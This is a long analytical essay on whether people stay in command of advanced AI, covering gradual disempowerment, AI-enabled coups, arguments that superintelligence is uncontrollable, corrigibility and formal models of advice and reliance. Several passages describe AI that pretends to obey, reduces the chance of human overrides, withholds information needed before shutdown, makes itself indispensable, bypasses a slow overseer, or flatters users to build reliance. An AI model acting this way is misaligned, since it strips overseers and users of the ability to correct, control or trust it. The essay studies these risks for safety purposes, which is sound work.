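Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of firms that adapt their models. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them, and honest AIs make the companies look bad. The companies come to believe their own assurances, and eventually their owners and employees have no truthful AI either. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, although he thought employees would have strong reasons to want honest AI for themselves.

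His advice to wait is sound for problems that people can still reverse when they notice them. A government can raise taxes or change the rules on company ownership after the trouble starts. It would find it harder to rebuild a police force that would refuse unlawful orders if machines now do the policing and the people who control them want to keep it that way. Waiting therefore makes sense only if people keep the means to act on what they learn.

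### Whether advice is too slow

The fourth view relies heavily on people asking their AIs for advice. A co-author of Kulveit et al. argued that competition would make this impossible, because once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, it would be "organizational suicide" to spend hours or weeks letting people make a thoughtful decision.

A sceptic replied that people could ask for advice and also let AIs run things. An obedient AI could make all the daily decisions at full speed, while its owners occasionally asked whether they were about to lose control. The sceptic thought the important question was who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

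The co-author then offered a simple model in which two teams of people and AIs compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B give the same instruction but add that the people must stay in charge. The co-author predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

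The sceptic saw no reason why only one team should survive, and thought the result depended on whether alignment was solved. If it was, team B's AI could compete in exactly the same way as team A's and still let people decide how to use the resources in the long run. The condition would cost almost nothing. If alignment wasn't solved, team B would have to stop and work on it. Suppose that B starts anywhere between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and that the leader takes everything. Without a delay, B wins half the time. If it spends a month on alignment, it wins the race only when it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the work itself succeeds half the time, B's chance of winning with its people in charge is

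2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The delay cuts B's chance of winning by two-thirds, but it happens only once. The sceptic thought this was the main point of disagreement, because the co-author expected the loss to continue. If staying in charge reduces team B's strength by 10 per cent once, B keeps 90 per cent from then on. If it reduces B's strength by 1 per cent a week relative to A (an invented figure), B has 59 per cent left after a year and about 7 per cent after five.

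The sceptic has the better argument about speed. The food supplier's manager loses time every week by reviewing every purchase, whereas an owner who reviews the company's aims once a year loses very little. Competition could therefore remove people from nearly all routine decisions and still leave them in charge of the aims. But the co-author also expected that checking whether an AI was aligned would remain expensive, even when it was. Each new AI would need such a check, and a rival that skipped it would gain a small advantage each time. Reviewing only the aims is safe only for people who already have good reason to trust their AI.

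### Fewer people who can refuse

Even if the fourth view is right, it leaves open which people stay in command. Leaders have always needed others to carry out their orders. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls the resulting limits on leaders' power "implicit guardrails". Employees may refuse to do something illegal, or tell the public about it. Most soldiers wouldn't fire on civilians even if a commander ordered it. Fisher argues that once AI does the work of companies, governments and armies, power may rest solely with their leaders.

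*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how obedient AI could help people seize power. Coups have needed many people's cooperation, but leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to themselves would no longer need it. The same danger arises if someone secretly makes widely used AIs loyal to them, or if a small group has sole access to the most capable systems.

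An invented example shows how much protection the need for cooperation can give. Suppose a president wants to do something plainly unlawful and needs 1,000 people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing. If each independently cooperates with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient AIs do most of the work and only ten people have to agree, that probability rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Assuming that nothing would happen without the president's order, its leverage has risen from almost nothing to about 0.9, while the other 990 people have lost theirs.

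Real people don't decide independently. Soldiers often go along with a coup because they expect everyone else to, and one refusal seldom stops it, so the calculation exaggerates how safe the old arrangement was. But it is right about the direction of the change, which is the same for lawful orders. A president with an obedient civil service would find it easier to carry out an ordinary policy that officials thought unwise.

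Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In his notes on the paper, Davidson describes an elite that lets markets take their course without trying to seize power. People who own capital or control AI stay powerful, and everyone else loses influence as their work loses its value. He thinks coups would concentrate power further, and he worries about them more. *Extreme power concentration* describes how either route might lead to states that answer to nobody and are more stable and totalitarian than any before them, even if AI reliably does what its operators want.

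Fisher proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to oversee an executive that also uses it, with people still in charge. This could restore some of the lost checks if those bodies had their own AIs and the power to enforce their decisions. Designers could also build AIs that refused unlawful orders, as the missile system in Plan A would. Such AIs would protect citizens by being less obedient to the person commanding them, so people who want obedient AI to keep everyone in command have to decide whom it should disobey and under whose rules.

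A leader who removed all these checks would also be taking a large personal risk. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. An obedient AI would make the leader's choices more decisive than anyone's in history, but if the AI has only been pretending to obey, he will have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped it.

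## Fifth view: nobody can command a superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that whoever built the first superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all". He rejects the fourth view's assumption that people can give orders to an AI however far its abilities exceed theirs.

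*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, had already made the basic claim that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Aguirre adds an account of what control consists of and several separate reasons to think people would lose it.

### What control would require

On Aguirre's account, people have meaningful control of an AI only if they can do five things:

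- understand the system
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency.

These limits correspond fairly closely to the three tests for a decisive choice. Without an override or an off switch, a refusal changes nothing. People who don't understand the system can't judge its proposals for themselves, and if they can't change its goals or stop it, they can't reverse a decision.

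Aguirre's five requirements are demanding but not absurd. Haider sets a much higher bar in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. He defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. No government has that kind of control over its army either, but it can change the army's orders, forbid certain weapons and dismiss a general. Aguirre's requirements describe this more limited kind of control, so an AI that failed them would be beyond control in a sense that matters in practice.

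Being out of control is also different from being dangerous. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), Aguirre said that parents try hard to keep their children safe, yet nobody thinks the children control their parents. Conversely, employees may do what a chief executive says while disagreeing with all of it. He expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable, so he thinks human survival would probably depend on whether it is aligned. The fifth view therefore predicts that human choices would stop being decisive, whether or not people came to harm.

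### Three arguments

Aguirre supports this with three arguments, which in outline run as follows:

- The argument from conflict: control sets people against the system they are controlling. A superintelligence would be faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. The side with those advantages wins eventually, whatever restrictions it starts under. So people would lose.
- The argument from the gap: control requires people to follow what a system is doing and correct it in time. A superintelligence would be too fast, too complex and too deep a thinker for that, even if it were perfectly aligned. So control would be impossible or meaningless.
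- The argument from competition: reliable controls need careful work. Companies and countries are racing, businesses gain by delegating to AI, and AI systems might spread by themselves. So people would fail to build good controls or would not keep them.

Only the argument from competition depends on rivals, which is how the fifth view differs from the third. The food supplier's careful manager could keep reviewing every purchase if her competitor disappeared. If a single public laboratory developed AI with excellent governance, no competitors and no deadline, most of the pressures behind gradual disempowerment would be gone, but the arguments from conflict and from the gap would still apply.

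### The slow chief executive

The paper illustrates the gap with the chief executive of a growing company whose staff experience time fifty times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, they live through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If she holds a meeting every Monday, they see her about once a year.

In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how the staff, who mean well but can't wait for her, find bureaucratic ways to bypass her until the company can run without her approval. Clark, who works at Anthropic, called the comparison "quite persuasive".

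This example is persuasive partly because nobody in it rebels. Aguirre gave a similar one when the podcast's host asked why a superintelligence couldn't be like a genie that obeys whoever owns the lamp. He imagined himself running a thousand times faster than his boss, who has told him to invent a fusion reactor, and needing to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If the boss took a day to reply, Aguirre would experience a wait of nearly three years, so he would probably just decide himself.

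In AI 2027, the leading AI of mid-2028 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person. If a president takes one day to consider a question, that AI can do as much thinking in the meantime as a person could in about 200 days.

People could not supervise such a system step by step while it ran at full speed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that speed and scale make oversight difficult in practice, and that some of an AI's actions may be impossible to undo. But people can make the system wait for their approval. Aguirre accepts that a system that must repeatedly seek approval runs at roughly human speed, and the loss from waiting is easy to estimate.

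Suppose the AI works for *T* hours of its own thinking time and then stops while a person spends one hour reviewing the result. The work takes *T*/200 hours by the clock, so the AI's average speed, in multiples of human speed, is

*T* ÷ (*T*/200 + 1).

| AI's thinking time between reviews | Average speed |
|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 7.7 times human speed |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33 times human speed |
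| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 182 times human speed |

An AI that stopped for review after each of its working days would lose about 96 per cent of its speed and still work nearly eight times as fast as a person. A company with a rival two months behind might refuse to slow down that much, but the public laboratory could easily do so. Controlling a fast AI therefore means giving up much of its speed, and competition makes that loss unacceptable.

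This calculation is weak because it assumes that review takes only an hour. A person may need far longer to follow eight hours of work by a much better mind, and may never manage it. If each review took a working year, the AI would get less done than an unaided person, and nobody would build it. The argument from the gap therefore depends much more on depth and complexity than on speed, though speed makes the story of the chief executive vivid.

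### Rules instead of approvals

A slow boss can set lasting rules instead of approving every step, like the owner who reviews only a company's aims. If people reviewed an AI's rules once a year, it would do 200 years of thinking between reviews. Rules can stay in force that long. Americans still live under a constitution drafted in 1787 by people they can't consult.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain that people could keep such control by limiting what a system is permitted to do, monitoring it automatically and rehearsing their response to trouble, provided that they can still restrain it when conditions change. The newsletter Understanding AI has similarly argued that AI will take over tactical decisions in war while generals keep the strategic ones. One reader objected that this assumes a limit to how intelligent AI can become, since an AI might eventually beat the generals at strategy too.

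The American constitution also depends on living judges and officials, who decide how its words apply to inventions its authors never imagined. This gives them much of the real authority. If AIs had to interpret the rules people gave them, real authority would move to the AIs in the same way. A rule keeps its authors in charge only if it needs very little interpretation, which might be true of a ban on using more than a certain amount of computing power.

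Aguirre has a more theoretical objection to simple rules. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. Roughly, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways of varying. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws said "do what the fern wants", the fern could not be said to control the company.

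The law is less damaging than it looks, because it applies only where different problems need different responses. A fuse has one response, breaking the circuit, yet it protects a house from overload whatever appliances are plugged in. Shutting down an AI is also a single response that might deal with many kinds of trouble. Unlike electricity, though, a superintelligence would make plans, so the comparison holds only if the AI doesn't resist being switched off.

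Aguirre also doesn't think people can solve the problem by having each AI align a slightly better one. In a footnote, the fern charms a six-year-old, who writes instructions for a slightly older child, who writes some for the next, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Every step may seem to work, but the company looks after the fern only as much as its chief executive, board and shareholders care about ferns. The story shows why success at every step so far is weak evidence about the last one, but it doesn't prove that careful researchers would fail, since they could test each AI before relying on it.

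Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". He reasons that people can't control something they can't understand or predict, and that anyone who could predict a superintelligence would be superintelligent too. This goes too far, because control may need only limited predictions. A chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win and that every move will be legal. In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that the formal results are less thorough and less well vetted than those of pure mathematics, and hopes that some carefully built system could have provable safety properties. *Control Inversion* allows the same exception, for formally verified systems whose abilities people expand gradually, but says this would require reversing current priorities almost completely. So the claim that nobody could command a superintelligence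 applies only to one built in anything like the present way.

### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

The argument from conflict depends on the assumption that people will compete with AI systems and lose. Bales tests the reasoning behind this assumption by granting, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power and that their goals won't include human flourishing. He then asks whether people would lose power as a result.

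People might not lose power when AI gains it, because "power" has two meanings. Power *over* someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, and a party that holds it illegitimately dominates the other. Power *to* do things can grow for one party without shrinking for another. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too. The standard case for expecting AI to seek power is that money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, which concerns power to do things. So the argument that AI will gain power and people must therefore lose it uses the word in two different senses.

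Bales finds longer arguments that could work, but each needs further assumptions. An AI might want to control people for their labour or to stop them interfering. It would have these reasons to dominate them only while it was strong enough to do so but still weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it is unclear how long an AI would stay in it, or whether it exists at all. Force would also have to work better than trade, which often takes fewer resources and is safer even for the stronger side.

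Whether an AI has a reason to take control also depends on the scope of its goals. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, has a reason to direct the whole of civilisation towards that end, while one whose goal is to give good advice about a single trade in the next minute does not. Bales regards it as an open empirical question which kind developers will end up with. He concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

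This weakens the argument from conflict considerably. A superintelligence that nobody could command might leave people alone to run their towns, schools and governments, and their choices about those could still be decisive. But they would stay so only while the superintelligence had no use for the same land or energy. Bales notes that a very capable AI could harm people simply by changing the world around them.

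His objections barely apply to the argument from the gap, because it doesn't require the AI to seek anything. The slow chief executive loses control of the company even though her staff never dominate her and may make her very rich.

### Weaker and stronger parties in history

People who expect humanity to lose to a superintelligence often point to conquests. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Hernán Cortés had brought down the Aztec Empire a decade earlier, also with a small Spanish force. These cases show that numbers and wealth are poor protection against an opponent with better weapons and organisation.

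The Spanish conquests of the Incas and Aztecs don't show that the more capable side wins by cleverness alone. The Incas were emerging from a civil war. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought for Cortés, and smallpox had killed many of the Aztec defenders. The examples are also selective. At Adwa in 1896, an Ethiopian army with its own modern rifles defeated the invading Italians. That fits Buterin's argument that people would be safer with capable AI on their side.

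The East India Company is a closer parallel, because it gained much of its power by permission. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. His successors kept their title for nearly a century while the Company took over more of India, and by the end they had little more than formal authority.

OpenAI provides a small modern example. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. He returned because too many people depended on him, and superior intelligence had little to do with it. Even more people would depend on a superintelligence that ran hospitals and power grids.

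The weaker side in these cases did not create the stronger one or choose its goals, which is what people hope to do with AI. The Roman Republic came closer when it appointed dictators in emergencies. It gave them sweeping powers for up to six months and expected them to give those powers back, which for a long time they did. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) warns that such arrangements tend to expand and become normal once the conditions that stabilise them weaken, as happened in Rome with Julius Caesar. A Roman dictator also had only a limited advantage over other Romans and had to live among them afterwards, which exposed him to social pressure that might not work on a superintelligence at all.

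### An AI that wants correction

The best reply to the argument from conflict is that an AI need not be an adversary. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown. If people could build a corrigible superintelligence, they could overrule it without having to defeat it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this would be unusual. On its account, almost any AI that regards its goal as settled has a reason to make human overrides less likely, because an override might stop it from achieving the goal. This applies even to an AI that wants people to flourish, since it can reduce the chance of an override without harming anyone. People might end up with a veto they could never use. The paper makes an exception for an AI that sees overrides as useful, either as evidence about what its goal should be or as a way to catch its own mistakes.

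An invented example shows how the exception works. An AI that cares only about people's interests has a plan that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first asks a person who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the AI prefers to ask.

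If the person judges correctly only with probability *q*, the value of asking falls to

0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4.

This is more than 2 only if *q* is above 0.6. An AI that wants correction because it is informative will therefore want it least on the questions people understand worst, which might be most of the important questions for a superintelligence. So the reply is strong when people and AI are close in ability but weakens as the gap grows.

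Developers could instead try to make an AI that accepts correction even when it expects to learn nothing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* objects that this only restates the alignment problem, because somebody still has to instil that value. The paper also considers an AI that concludes on its own that it should accept correction, because human trust helps it govern. That reason would presumably disappear if the AI stopped needing trust. People also could not safely test such an AI's sincerity by giving it a real opportunity to refuse.

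None of these difficulties proves that a corrigible superintelligence is impossible, and Aguirre's argument from conflict does not apply to one. People could stop such a system, and their refusals would take effect, but they might rarely have grounds to refuse. *Human Control* (2023), which gives mathematical definitions of control over shutdown, points out that an AI that would obey any shutdown order can still avoid receiving one by making itself indispensable. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly describe an organisation that keeps the authority to switch a system off but has no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

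### The choice that remains

If Aguirre is right, people have one decisive choice about superintelligence: whether to build it. A decision not to build easily passes the third test because people can reconsider it every year, whereas a decision to build fails the test permanently. This difference is a reason to wait even for someone who thinks the fifth view is only fairly likely to be true.

Aguirre's essay proposes that governments limit the computing power companies may use to train and run AI, and that they hold developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Companies could still develop AI with only one or two of those properties, including powerful tools for science and medicine. He told Clearer Thinking that the limit on computing power is a blunt instrument, but one that governments can measure and audit. Like the pause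 in Plan A, it would need both America and China to take part. He hopes each would agree out of self-interest, because neither government wants a system it can't control.

Aguirre expects AGI to be able to design its own improved successors, so people would only have to ask it to, or let it. The decisive choice, and the last chance to refuse superintelligence, may therefore come earlier, when people decide whether to build AI that can do this research by itself.

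He doesn't rule out superintelligence permanently. The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* allows that people may one day build more powerful and independent systems, as long as humanity as a whole deliberately chooses to and knows how to do it safely. This is fairly close to Plan A, but Plan A treats handing over control as a separate decision, whereas on the fifth view anyone who builds a superintelligence has already handed over control.

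That difference matters for a dispute under way in early December 2026. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive had denied that he or his company supports handing control of the future to AI. Williams doubted this, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Aguirre's argument implies that Amodei's sincerity matters less than what his company builds.

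## Does the right to refuse advice keep a person in charge?

On the fourth view, people with obedient AI stay in command partly because they can always say no to it. On the fifth, saying no to a much better mind is worth little. Two mathematical models help show when each view is right. In both, the adviser never disobeys and every refusal takes effect, so disobedience can't explain any influence the person loses.

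### A boss who knows less than her adviser

Aghion and Tirole model a boss who can choose one of several projects, or none, with the help of an adviser who works for her. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. With probability *E*, the boss learns what every project is worth, and with probability *e*, the adviser does. If she knows, she picks her favourite, whatever he proposes. If only he knows, he proposes his own favourite.

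Let her best result be worth 1 to her, doing nothing 0, and his favourite project *a* on average. The closer their goals are, the higher *a* is. As long as *a* is above zero, a boss who knows nothing does best to approve whatever he proposes. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *a*.

Suppose the adviser is good at his job, with *e* = 0.9.

| Boss knows the facts | Adviser's proposal decides | Her payoff if *a* = 0.8 | Her payoff if *a* = 0.2 |
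|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 45% of cases | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 1% of the time | 89% of cases | 0.72 | 0.19 |

If the adviser's goals move away from the boss's, a boss who knows the facts half the time loses about a third of her payoff. A boss who almost never knows them loses about three-quarters, although she has the same right to refuse.

The model also shows what that right is worth. Suppose the boss signs it away, so that the adviser gets his favourite whenever he knows the facts, and she chooses only when he has found nothing. Her payoff is then *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *E*. If both of them go on investigating as much as before, the right to overrule him is worth the difference between the two payoffs, which simplifies to

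*E* × *e* × (1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.2, the right is worth 0.36 to the boss who knows the facts half the time and 0.007 to the one who almost never does. It has value only when the boss and the adviser both know the facts and disagree. As *E* approaches zero, the boss's payoff approaches *e* × *a*, which depends on the adviser's skill and goals and not on her rights.

Making him prove what his project is worth does little to protect her. If he proves that it is worth 0.2 to her, she still approves it, because her only alternatives are to do nothing or guess blindly. Proof helps her more when some of the serious proposals would leave her worse off than doing nothing, because she can then refuse to sign until he produces evidence that rules those out. In that case, the right to refuse protects her against a disaster, but not against a mediocre plan that suits him.

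### Refusing only keeps things as they are

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) study bargaining in which one side makes proposals and the other can only accept them or keep the status quo. In the simplest version, the proposer knows exactly what the other side wants and makes a single offer.

Suppose a programme gets £10 million a year, a minister would like it to get £50 million, and the AI that drafts her budget favours £100 million. The AI can propose £89 million, and she will accept because that is £39 million from what she wants, while the status quo is £40 million from it. Her veto has saved £11 million but left her a long way from £50 million. If the programme currently got nothing, the AI could have proposed almost the full £100 million. A veto is therefore weakest in a crisis, when the status quo is worst.

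A minister does better if she can make a counter-proposal, and she may also do better if the AI has to guess her preferences. But an AI that talks to officials for hours every day, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027, wouldn't have to guess much.

Giving the veto to a committee may not help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature in which one person makes a series of proposals, tailoring each to the policy left in place by the last vote. That person gets their favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, even if the voters think ahead. The result requires the voters' preferences to meet a condition, which holds when there are many possible policies, as in dividing up money. An oversight committee that votes only on an AI's proposals could be in the same position as these voters. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the same point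 about companies, where a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the final sign-off.

### Why the boss may stay uninformed

The obvious remedy is for the boss to find out more, but she may have good reasons not to. In a version of the model with deadlines, Aghion and Tirole let her investigate after she sees the proposal, while every week of delay costs her a week of benefits. If she values all weeks equally, she approves without checking whenever

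*a* ÷ (1 − *a*) ≥ *h* × *T*,

where *h* is her initial chance per week of learning the facts and *T* is the number of weeks for which the decision matters. With *h* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5, she approves unread anything that matters for ten weeks or less. A company whose rival is two months behind has less time than that.

The adviser may not want her to know more either. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains from making her investigation easier only if her favourite project gives him, on average, more than a fraction *e* of what he gets from his own (90 per cent if *e* = 0.9). The better he is at finding things out, the closer their goals have to be for him to gain by helping her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the model to AI and pointed out that an AI with goals of its own might have reason to withhold what people need to know before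 using an off switch. An AI that simply wanted people to understand its plans would have no such reason.

Honest advice can also make people check less. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) describes a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who has one of three conditions. Treatment helps a lot in one, helps a little in another and does harm in the third. Without AI, the doctor orders tests. With AI advice, she may be confident enough to skip them, and her decisions can then be worse on average, even though she reasons perfectly and the advice contains real information. (This can't happen when there are only two possible conditions.) Making the AI more informative can make her decisions even worse before they improve.

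A better-informed person does not always get more say. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI assistant that can either act at once or wait for a human's approval. In some cases, the best arrangement has the assistant wait less when the human knows more, though the two together do at least as well as they would if the human knew less. How often an AI asks permission is therefore a poor measure of how much people understand.

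### What this means for the five views

The strongest support for the first view comes from the model. Switching from an adviser with *a* = 0.2 to one with *a* = 0.8 raises the boss's payoff by 0.27 if she knows the facts half the time, and by 0.53 if she almost never does. So if leaders are about to fall far behind their AIs, choosing which AI to trust is the most valuable decision they have left. But to choose well, they need to tell a good AI from a bad one in advance, and OpenBrain's committee has only inconclusive evidence about Agent-4 when it votes.

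These results support the fourth view only in part. A boss who knows almost nothing still gets 0.72 from an adviser whose goals are close to hers, so obedient AI could serve people very well. But the adviser's proposal determines the outcome in 89 per cent of cases, and her approvals in those cases fail the test of own judgement, so she stays in command only in the sense that she is served well.

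The second and third views are about *E*. Plan A's long pause is meant to keep *E* high by holding AI at a level where experts can still follow some of the work. Competition has led the food supplier, who reads one purchase in twenty, to let *E* fall to 0.05. For the fifth view, the model supports the argument from the gap but can't support the argument from conflict, because it assumes that the adviser gives way whenever the boss overrules him.

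### An adviser that people learn to rely on

The boss in this model makes one decision and works out each time whether to approve. Most people don't do that with advice they get every day. Someone who uses an AI for driving directions may check the routes at first, stop checking because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way without the AI.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds a model around this habit. Its central quantity is reliance, written *ε*, which is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the person does what the adviser recommends with probability *ε*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance is a state variable, meaning that it carries over from one round to the next:

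next round's *ε* = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*).

Here *δ* is how fast the habit fades and *η* is how strongly the latest message builds it. With *δ* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.1, a reliance of 0.2 rises to 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27.

The adviser tries to get as much approval from the person as it can. It can give the most useful answer, which leaves the person's habit of deferring unchanged, or a slightly less useful one that flatters the person and builds reliance. The flattering answer earns less approval now. But people who already defer to an adviser question it less and rate the same answer higher, so flattery brings more approval in every later round. The adviser will flatter only if it gives enough weight to that later approval, and it can do so without wanting power.

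In Oberman's example, a flattering message costs 0.1 of approval and closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to full reliance. Each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round, and the habit doesn't fade. The first flattering message therefore brings in 0.01 in each later round. The adviser gives each round 95 per cent of the weight of the one before. In a session of fifteen rounds, the first message has fourteen later rounds in which to pay off, and they are worth

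0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097.

Over fifteen rounds, the adviser's total gain from flattery is just under the 0.1 it loses by flattering, so it never flatters. A sixteenth round raises the total gain to about 0.102, which is enough for the adviser to flatter. If sessions never end, flattery benefits the adviser only if it gives the next round more than 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91 of the weight it gives the present one.

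The sixteenth round is where flattery starts to pay, but it does very little harm by itself. Applying Oberman's formulas to other session lengths shows how the damage grows:

| Rounds in a session | Flattering messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 60 | 34 | 29% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

If there is no time limit and the adviser gives each round 99 per cent of the weight of the previous one, reliance reaches about 90 per cent. In the example, the person values only a hard task and the adviser always recommends an easier one, so at 47 per cent reliance the person loses 47 per cent of the value they could have achieved alone.

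An inspector who tested this adviser at launch would find that the person ignored its advice. Every later message would also pass inspection, because no single message can sway someone more than their current reliance on the adviser allows. Oberman concludes that safety depends on how long the relationship lasts and how much the adviser remembers, as well as on what the AI is like.

### What a cap and a reset can repair

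One safeguard is a cap on reliance that the conversation can't change, such as a rule that people must make 95 per cent of their decisions without following the AI. This limits their future losses, which in the example are never more than 5 per cent a round. But the adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap, and the cap doesn't undo what has already happened.

Suppose a health minister wants to keep her forty small hospitals, but an AI urges her every month to sell them, which would be permanent. Each month there is a one in twenty chance that she follows its advice. The probability that she still has the hospitals is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, after twenty months and less than 1 per cent after a hundred. A low limit on how often she follows the advice delays a permanent loss but doesn't prevent it.

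The other safeguard is to wipe the adviser's memory regularly and start the relationship again. If sessions are short enough, they end before flattery can benefit the adviser, so it has no reason to flatter. But a reset doesn't bring back the hospitals. It also does little to protect someone who trusts the AI from the first message, or who meets one that can win them over in a single session.

The calculation for resets assumes that reliance falls back to zero, but reliance is partly the person's own habit, which wiping the AI's memory doesn't erase. If the habit survives, a company that trained its AI to earn approval over many months would still profit from flattery. Neither resets nor caps restore skills that people have lost through disuse. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and an adviser that forgets everything is less useful. Oberman also notes that the people who enforce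 a cap may use the AI themselves.

The model fits the third view best. The person gradually loses influence through messages that are each harmless, and nobody can point to the one that mattered. This requires a long relationship, an adviser that seeks approval, and reliance that grows whether or not the advice is good. The model describes one person and one adviser, so it doesn't show that a whole society would lose influence the same way. It gives the second view some support, because the safeguards that work are limits set from outside the conversation. It gives little support to the first or fifth, since even a fairly weak AI could do this, and Oberman says the dangerous capability is persistence rather than intelligence.

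The most telling case for the fourth view is an adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person loses nothing, but at 90 per cent reliance they could secure only a tenth of what they value if the adviser changed. They are therefore in charge only as long as its recommendations match what they would choose.

### Rival advisers

Both models have a single adviser, and competition between advisers could change the results. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor whose medical AIs each favour the drugs of the company that paid for them. None is aligned with her, but if every relevant drug company has an AI, their biases cancel out and the average of their goals matches hers.

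Suppose a person tests every company's AI and uses the one that serves her best. If she were getting less than a perfectly aligned AI would give her, any company could win her over by offering perfectly aligned advice. Because the companies' goals average out to hers, a change that is better for her must also be better for at least one company, and that company would make the offer. So competition gives her roughly what an aligned AI would. In the paper's simulations, adding one rival to a single adviser usually made a large difference.

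The argument works only if the user can tell which adviser serves her best, and a boss with *E* = 0.01 can't. It also fails when the advisers share a bias. If every medical AI preferred drugs to surgery, no mixture of them would match the doctor's goals. And if the user chose advisers by how much she enjoyed their advice, she would choose Oberman's flatterer.

Rival AIs also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If their errors are about equally large, averaging three such AIs reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. Averaging three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it about as much as averaging 2.1.

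GPT-4o is now an old model, but more capable models may be worse in this respect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. A president who consults AIs from three companies may therefore avoid one company's bias but still get the same wrong answer from all three.

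### Advice that people can check

Easy checking helps in the first model because it raises *E*. With a badly matched adviser, raising *E* from 1 per cent to 50 per cent increases the boss's payoff from 0.19 to 0.59. Some advice is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. A plan for forty hospitals is harder to check, so a minister would probably ask a second AI to review it.

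*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two AIs doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. Its test catches some shared errors by giving the AIs pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. An AI that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, but an AI that is consistently wrong would pass the test.

People could also keep the decisions they can check and delegate others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating every decision to an AI is rational only if its values match ours almost perfectly, but that delegating particular kinds of problem can make sense even with a moderate mismatch. A minister might let an AI schedule ambulances but leave decisions about closing hospitals to people.

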